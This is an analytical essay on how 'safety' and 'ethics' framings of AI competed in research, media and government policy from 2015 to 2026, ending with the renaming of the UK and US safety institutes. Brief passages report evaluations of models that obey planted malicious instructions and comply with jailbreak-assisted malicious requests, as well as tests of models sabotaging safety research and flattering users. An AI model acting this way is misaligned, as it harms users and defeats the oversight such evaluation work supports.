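*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025.

| Word group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the web articles used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included "ethics". The words appeared in 17 percent of the company's 180 research publications, and two of the three papers that used them most had outside co-authors. When Wilfley and colleagues used a program to group related phrases, ethics did not emerge as an organising category in either collection, while safety was central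 to the web articles.

The study doesn't adjust for the amount of text OpenAI published each year, so part of the growth may come from longer or more frequent articles. That cannot explain why "safety" grew sixfold in 2023 while "ethics" hardly appeared. Word counts are also an unreliable measure of framing, which is a larger problem. An article about protecting children from sexual images counts towards "safety", although the harm belongs under the ethics framing. The word "policy" peaked in 2017 because machine-learning researchers use it for a program's rule for choosing actions. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, but the company could hardly have used the word "ethics" to look responsible when it rarely used the word at all. If anything, "safety" had taken over the role that "ethics" played for companies in 2018.

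### Scientists and the Swedish opinion pages

The scientists who signed the extinction statement gave it most of its authority, but it is hard to measure whether scientists led the wider debate. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, tried to do so for Sweden by searching the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group.

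Bruinsma and colleagues sorted the articles by whether their main argument concerned a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk. Of the 42 articles about risk, 22 had only academic authors and three were by politicians. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most politicians' articles raised no risk. They tentatively conclude that academics were leading the debate, in a country where parties had traditionally shaped opinion on technical subjects.

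But these academics were mostly not warning about extinction. Only 11 of the 74 articles concerned long-term risk, and articles about present risks increased much more after ChatGPT's release. Computer scientists wrote none of the long-term articles, and a single mathematician wrote four of them.

Counting authors also cannot show that they influenced anyone. Professors write opinion articles partly because they have no vote in parliament, and ministers have other ways to set an agenda. Only one person coded each article, so nobody knows how often two coders would have disagreed, and the totals for some groups of authors differ slightly between parts of the paper. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (translated title), but a colleague coded those two. There is no equivalent count for Britain or the United States,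 but the dates suggest that scientists and company executives both spoke about extinction before the heads of government did.

### What governments adopted

| Remedy | Prominent supporters | Result by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Sunak, Hogarth, the large AI companies | Institutes in Britain and the United States |
| Reports on models above a computing threshold | Future of Life Institute, RAND researchers | Required by Biden's order |
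| Voluntary commitments | The White House, the large AI companies | Promises in July and at Bletchley |
| Licences for frontier models | Altman, Matheny, Blumenthal and Hawley | None |
| A pause, or a limit on the size of models | Future of Life Institute | None |
| New liability for harm | Future of Life Institute | None |
| An international agency | Altman, Marcus | None; governments agreed to hold more summits |

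The adopted measures gave officials information about frontier models but no power to stop a developer. The British institute could test a model before release only if the company allowed it. Clark said that the institute moved "as quickly as a tech startup", which is useful evidence of its competence, although the institute tests his company's models.

Some people who feared extinction had wanted much more from the summit. Before it took place, *Taking control* (2023) classed voluntary measures that did not address extinction as "insufficient". For an "adequate" result, governments had to acknowledge the danger of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI models. The governments at Bletchley did neither. The safety framing had reached heads of government within a year, but its most committed supporters did not get the remedy they thought it required.

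People who wanted action on AI's present harms feared that talk of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention, a claim researchers have since tested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, told Politico that Congress might give the subject only one chance. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights.

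They did get something from Biden's order, which had separate sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. It told federal agencies to issue guidance against discrimination by software that screens tenants, to advise government contractors on fair hiring with AI, and to study AI's use in policing and sentencing. It also led to rules in March 2024 that required federal agencies to test their own AI systems for discrimination and stop using those that failed to meet minimum standards. In this respect the order restrained federal agencies more than the companies training the largest models. The duties on agencies and companies both depended on the president's support, and the next president revoked the order in January 2025.

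## Tests of whether safety and ethics concerns crowd each other out

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a similar complaint in the same journal in 2016, but more was at stake in 2023, when heads of government were discussing extinction.

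Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023) that talk of extinction protects companies whose AI products already cause harm. Hanna is research director of the institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software used to cheat workers of their wages. They said AI laboratories publish research that exaggerates what their models can do, and outsiders cannot check it because the companies keep the training data secret. People who fear extinction then cite this research. In their account, officials worry about imaginary machines and accept voluntary promises, as the White House did in July 2023, while the harmful products stay on sale.

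Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had answered the pause letter in much the same way. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They therefore rejected the letter's definition of the problem even though they supported some of its remedies.

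In a later version of the argument, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why the two concerns might be unable to share attention. They wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They accept that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other. But they argue that under calculations like Nick Bostrom's, which count future lives, present harms, however serious, always count for less than future ones.

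### The replies

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial within a month. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) turned that reply into a general principle: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He used the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

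Price suggests that the acceptable risk from AI is at most that of a commercial flight, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. To dismiss the danger, *Nature*'s editors would have needed strong reasons to think the chance was even lower, and Price argues that they could not have had them, especially when leading researchers in the field were worried.

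This is a good answer to the claim that extinction deserves no attention, but a weaker one to the claim that it gets too much, because the principle isn't a guide to dividing a budget. It also relies on the kind of arithmetic that Loi and colleagues distrust. At a 1 percent risk, the expected toll rises to 80 million deaths, which no estimate of the harm from biased hiring software could match. Price accepts that money and time are limited, but thinks this is a reason to address both kinds of risk together, since decisions made now will constrain what people can do later.

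Others also rejected the choice between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan argued in Time's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, wrote that the policy group she belonged to considered both present harms and uncertain future ones urgent, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

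### Three claims in one

Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She was making two claims, one about money and researchers and the other about lawmakers. Critics also fear that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. Each of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, the public could worry about both present and hypothetical harms while the legislature has time to pass a bill on only one of them.

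All three are hard to test. Suppose a Senate subcommittee holds 20 hearings a year, two of them on discrimination by AI. The next year, after a famous letter about extinction, it holds three hearings on extinction and three on discrimination. Discrimination's share of the AI hearings has fallen from all to half, but it gets one more hearing than it did the year before, and the extra AI hearings may have replaced hearings on broadband. The critics could still be right if the subcommittee would have held five hearings on discrimination without the letter.

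The best-known defence against the distraction argument is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In it, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues asked whether talk of extinction had turned politics towards the future, and whether such a turn would draw attention away from present harms. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown. That rules out the crudest version of the argument, in which present harms disappear from view, but it doesn't show how much attention those harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

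### What headlines do to public concern

The effect on the public is the easiest to test, because researchers can decide who hears the warning. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

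Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, another on its immediate risks and the third on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

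The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
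| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result leaned towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of those tests would look like real effects by chance alone. They adjusted for the number of tests, and the result then just missed the threshold, at 5.1 percent. In June the estimate was slightly positive, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

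The June experiment did not repeat the May one exactly. Half of the May participants were British, while all of the June participants were American. The June participants also each rated several statements about immediate harms, rather than one as in May. A small distracting effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

Ratings are also a weak test of distraction because participants don't have to choose between concerns. They can rate extinction, bias and unemployment all nine out of ten, whereas a foundation with $10 million to give away cannot fund all three in full. The experiment also compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, so it did not test the effect of an extinction story replacing one about wrongful arrests, as may happen in a newspaper. And participants spent only a few minutes reading five headlines, while officials and donors heard the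 warnings for months from people they knew. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in the institutions that set agendas and distribute money.

### Which warnings persuade people to act

Campaigners care more about whether people will act than whether they are worried. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages, so each person saw each message about three times, alongside different messages each time.

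Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lowest, with existential risk last.

The researchers worked for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to raise public concern about AI. They believe that the existential risk is real and want the public to demand rules against it, so they recommend talking about jobs and children to build that demand. The mass transit advocates John Kingdon described used the same tactic. If campaigners take the advice, people who fear extinction will be publicising present harms, which is nearly the opposite of what *Nature* accused them of.

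They also chose the messages, and the result supports the strategy they already favoured. Wording mattered a good deal. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that without it the mental health theme would have moved up to the middle of the ranking. The method measures how much more compelling one message is than another, but not whether even the winning messages would get anyone to sign.

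The ethics framing did not win either. No theme covered biased software, surveillance or wrongful arrest, and the closest one, inequality, finished near the bottom. The test suggests that Americans respond to dangers they can imagine happening in their own families.

### Who writes papers with whom

Testing the claim about researchers requires evidence of what they work on. The largest study of their work is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. After a language model removed irrelevant papers, 6,442 remained.

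Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper counts as purely about safety or purely about ethics only if all its matching terms come from one list, so a paper with four safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.8 and counts as mixed. By this rule, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of authors who had written papers together and measured what share of the links connected two people in the same category. They found 83.1 percent, clearly more than when they shuffled the category labels among the authors at random.

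The network covered only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps. The overall figure of 83.1 percent is also higher than the figures for safety researchers (73.5 percent) and ethics researchers (68.2 percent). This suggests that the overall figure either leaves out mixed authors or counts links between them as staying within a camp. Either way, it probably overstates the separation.

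Sorting by keyword can also err in the other direction. A researcher with nine papers on safety is classified as mixed if a tenth contains one word from the ethics list. Two papers on how to examine a model's internal workings may be placed in different camps because one uses the term "interpretability" and the other "transparency". The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, although many safety researchers avoid academic venues.

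The connections between safety and ethics researchers seem to depend on very few people, but nearly all of this concentration would appear however one divided the researchers, because a few prolific people hold the whole network together. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship routes between the two camps, and the top 5 percent lie on 88 percent. Roytburg and Miller call these links fragile and note that 5 percent of the papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections. When the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled, however, the figures for authors are still 53 and 86 percent.

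The share of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher who are linked by a chain of co-authors is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of these pairs connect, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, which is a real but moderate gap.

None of this shows that one field took researchers from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together either, but that isn't evidence that heart surgery draws researchers away from dermatology. A test would have to follow people's careers to find out, for instance, how many students who began in fairness research moved to safety when safety grants grew, and whether they would have stayed in AI research without those grants.

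### What the news covered

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 English-language articles from six countries that described harm from AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement. A language model summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into the seven categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories.

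| Category of risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 35% | 29% | 25% | 45% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 31% | 38% | 39% | 35% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 21% | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 15% | 19% |

The category that includes loss of control, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", was not among the most covered in any country. It reached 21 percent in Israel, 20 percent in the United States, and less elsewhere. In American coverage, it was as common as discrimination. These figures overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily.

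So extinction did not dominate the news in these countries. The study doesn't show whether it displaced other concerns, because it combines almost three years of articles and doesn't compare the months before and after May 2023. An article can also appear in several categories, so one category can grow without another shrinking. Allaham and colleagues retrieved only 17.5 percent of the relevant articles they had located, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and nearly two thirds of the final collection was American.

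A comparison of American outlets found that discrimination and toxic content came up in 36 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 25 percent from left-wing ones. Both sides described AI systems as biased, but they objected to different biases and wanted different things done about them. Right-wing articles complained of chatbots skewed against conservatives and of a Google model that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested after a false face recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. The higher share in right-wing outlets therefore doesn't show that they had adopted the ethics framing.

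### Money and lawmakers' time

Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This is evidence that safety research had a large donor, but not that AI ethics lost anything, since Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics or malaria, which it also funded.

The main donors to ethics groups did not withdraw in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI that serves the public, largely on present harms. These are only a few publicly known grants, and foundations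 often plan grants long in advance. No public record covers funding for both fields year by year. Rejected applications would be the best sign that money was diverted, but donors don't publish them. Spending inside AI companies is even harder to trace.

Among lawmakers, the balance between the two concerns varied by venue. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe and one with rights, democracy and fairness. Only one of the Senate's nine forums in 2023 was about catastrophic risk. Biden's order covered both subjects, and the reports of American state committees discussed discrimination but not machines that pursue their own goals. A summit of governments tends to focus on dangers that cross borders, so Bletchley is weak evidence of a general shift towards catastrophic risk.

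Daniel Schiff's method for testing whether tweets by the public led those by members of Congress could be used to test whether weeks with more talk of extinction in Congress were followed by fewer mentions of bias than usual. Schiff's data end in 2019, before the dispute began. Records of committee calendars, staff hours and abandoned bills would be better evidence, but nobody has assembled them.

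The 2025 Paris summit offers a rough test. Policymakers turned away from existential risk there, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which welcomed the shift because resources were limited. If fear of extinction had been the main obstacle to action on bias, that action should then have become easier. But governments and economic conditions changed at the same time, so a failure to act on bias wouldn't prove that the main obstacle was something else.

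Counting hearings would miss one form of distraction: a legislature may spend as many hours on AI's harms as before but invite different experts. Once extinction is the problem, the natural witnesses are the people who build the largest models, rather than a tenants' lawyer who knows about screening software. In Joseph Gusfield's terms, ownership of the problem has changed. Hanna and Bender's complaint about corporate research is partly about this change, which none of the studies above measures. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies use alarming claims to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

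### More than two camps

Most of these tests assume that people belong either to safety or to ethics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the two camps stereotypes that influence the debate but describe it poorly. People in both camps distrust technology companies, want binding rules and fear that today's design flaws will be hard to remove later. People within each camp disagree about open models, the pace of progress and how much control developers have. The labels are also misleading, because a wrongful arrest is a safety issue for the person arrested and concern for future generations is an ethical position.

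Bristow and colleagues still find differences between the two groups. Safety researchers tend to aim at the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including people not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The groups also disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, which Bristow and colleagues consider one of the main causes of the groups' disputes over money and urgency.

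People's stated arguments can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement is about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI's risks. The models broke each argument into its premises, paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. The table shows which kinds of premise underlay the disagreements.

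| Root of the disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can correct mistakes and use good systems against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks there would be no second attempt after a failure on that scale. Evidence could in principle change either man's mind. The debate about AI companions is different, because some guests doubt that comfort from a machine is worth having even if it works.

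Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the study compares optimists with pessimists rather than safety researchers with ethics researchers. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may be an executive with no interest in bias. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them.

Some researchers have tried to put both kinds of harm on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts. One participant wrote that practical measures could not bring deaths from discrimination below 100 over five years, and would struggle to keep the cost under $20 billion a year. Such estimates help people who disagree about the size of a harm, but do little to address Loi and colleagues' objection to weighing a violation of someone's rights against a larger harm elsewhere.

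Calling the risk of losing control of AI a "distraction" also assumes an answer to how likely that is, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. People who put the chance near zero will consider an hour of Senate time on it wasted even if no hearing on bias was cancelled to make room, while people who put it at 10 percent may consider the hour worthwhile even if a bias hearing was cancelled.

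## Governments replace safety with security, 2024 to 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered weapons, biased software and machines that evade human control. Over the next two years the American and British governments kept talking about weapons but said much less about bias, and both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

The change began under Biden, who signed a national security memorandum in October 2024 that made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies testing their models. The memorandum required the institute to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts by themselves. A month later the institute formed a task force on national security testing with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security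 departments. By the time Donald Trump returned to office, much of the institute's work already concerned security.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

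A replacement order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later. Its stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. In a later order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

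The order required the largest developers to send in reports but never stopped them from releasing a model, so "paralyze" is too strong a word for its effect. The repeal ended those reports before the Commerce Department had finished a proposed rule to make them quarterly.

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI with weaker ones. The new rules still required tests and human oversight for high-impact uses, but dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination. Agencies still had to consider civil rights in their impact assessments.

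The meaning of "bias" also changed. In Biden's order it mostly meant unequal treatment of people. Trump's order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which concerns the political slant of what a chatbot writes. According to the magazine Wired, the institute's outside research partners received new instructions in March to reduce ideological bias, and these instructions left out AI safety and fairness.

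### From a Safety Summit to an Impact Summit

The summits that began at Bletchley changed their names too, partly because each host wanted something different.

| Summit | Host | What the host wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Agreement that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a leading role in dealing with it |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added |
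| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Investment, and AI that is sustainable and open to all |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Practical uses in development, and more say and computing power for poorer countries |

Safety was still prominent at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, Raimondo said that "safety fosters innovation", and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a network linking the American AI safety institute with those of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the EU's AI Office.

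France chose the name "Action Summit" before Trump's election, so he can't have been the reason for it. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organisers hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry dominated by rivalry between the US and China. President Emmanuel Macron promoted French nuclear power to supply data centres with electricity, and announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

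The American vice president, JD Vance, went further on 11 February. He told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He also complained about European rules on online content and privacy, and said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. Critics had made the same argument against Sam Altman's proposal for licences.

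Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. The speech therefore framed AI as a matter of both security and competition, but it was mainly about the risk of missing AI's opportunities, as in earlier American documents on AI.

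About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security.

### What the two institutes kept, added and dropped

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. On 3 June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

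The comparison below uses the documents that set out each body's work before and after.

| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | Kept | Kept |
| Voluntary work with developers | Kept | Kept |
| Crime | Added: a team with the Home Office on matters such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned |
| Foreign systems | Added: tests of models "wherever they come from" | Added: tests of "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
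| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Added: opposing "burdensome" foreign rules for American technology |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Missing from the announcement, restored ten days later | Not mentioned |

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's original remit, with four areas for early tests: abilities useful to criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The document also said that "both AI safety and security are in scope", so the institute could already work on security under its original name.

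The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the new name, said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 list had included bias but not freedom of speech, and its nearest items to the latter were disinformation and the effects of AI on democracy. American Republicans often described work on disinformation as censorship, as Vance had that week, so the government may have included the phrase to reassure them, though the documents don't show whether it did.

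The American remit changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can show that a model writes working attack code, whereas loss of control has not yet happened. Lutnick also said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", but in the same statement he promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

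Biden's memorandum had already made the institute industry's main contact in government and focused it on weapons and cyberattacks. Lutnick's additions mostly concerned other countries. In 2024 the institute's task abroad was to build a network with its counterparts, whereas the centre had to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

### The promise that the work would not change

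Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But in 2023 the UK government had promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Hogarth's account fits what the institute did better than it fits that promise, since the first model tests the institute published, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards.

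Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit of its AI institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports his warning that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

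Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But the competition dated from 2023, when the institute also had bias in its remit, and had given out less than half a million pounds. It was a separate and much smaller effort, so it did not answer Birtwistle's objection.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a different objection. Khlaaf noted the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI for military use before it was ready. Attackers can exploit frontier models and extract sensitive data from them, so using them in defence may itself endanger national security. Khlaaf wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The British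 announcement gave some grounds for concern about such partnerships, because it also publicised an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, but the same department was both seeking Anthropic as a supplier and testing its models.

The institute kept working on the risk of machines escaping control, although some observers thought it had dropped this too. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it no longer seemed to be working on "AI running amok". Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

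The institute's later work supports what he said. In May 2025 UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* listed human control of AI among the institute's priorities, alongside cyberattacks, disruption to society and AI's influence on people's opinions. The institute advertised for control and alignment teams "to counter loss of control". In April 2026 it published a test of whether AI models would sabotage research on AI safety, and a study of chatbots that flatter their users.

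Kyle's promise was therefore mostly true. The AI Security Institute lists alignment, control, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, all of which fit its 2023 remit. Bias and discrimination are missing from the list. The institute kept other effects on society but dropped the one that mattered most to the ethics framing.

The American centre's work moved further from safety, though some of it continued under the new name. Its most prominent publication of 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

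- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

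A safety institute would also have tested for the weaknesses in the first two results, which are useful to anyone choosing a model. The third result comes from a test of political bias, a subject the government had called censorship when it arose domestically. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Results from three models made by one company cannot support that claim about French or Canadian AI, or even about Chinese AI as a whole.

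More tests of Chinese models followed, including one in 2026 of a model from Zhipu. The company, by then called Z.ai, had signed the safety promises in Seoul two years earlier. NIST also lists a joint study with the British institute. The network of safety institutes continued as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

In autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens the centre's remit with Lutnick's 2025 wording, replacing "AI" with "SI", so the renaming changed very little on paper. The centre's work has become harder to check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader,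 had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. It still issues draft guidance for public comment.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The distinction between the two British names nearly disappears in Chinese, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security, and translators have to choose which English word to use. *Anquan* is translated as "safety" in the official English title of China's main framework on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but as "security" in the English name of the committee that wrote it, which includes the word "Cybersecurity".

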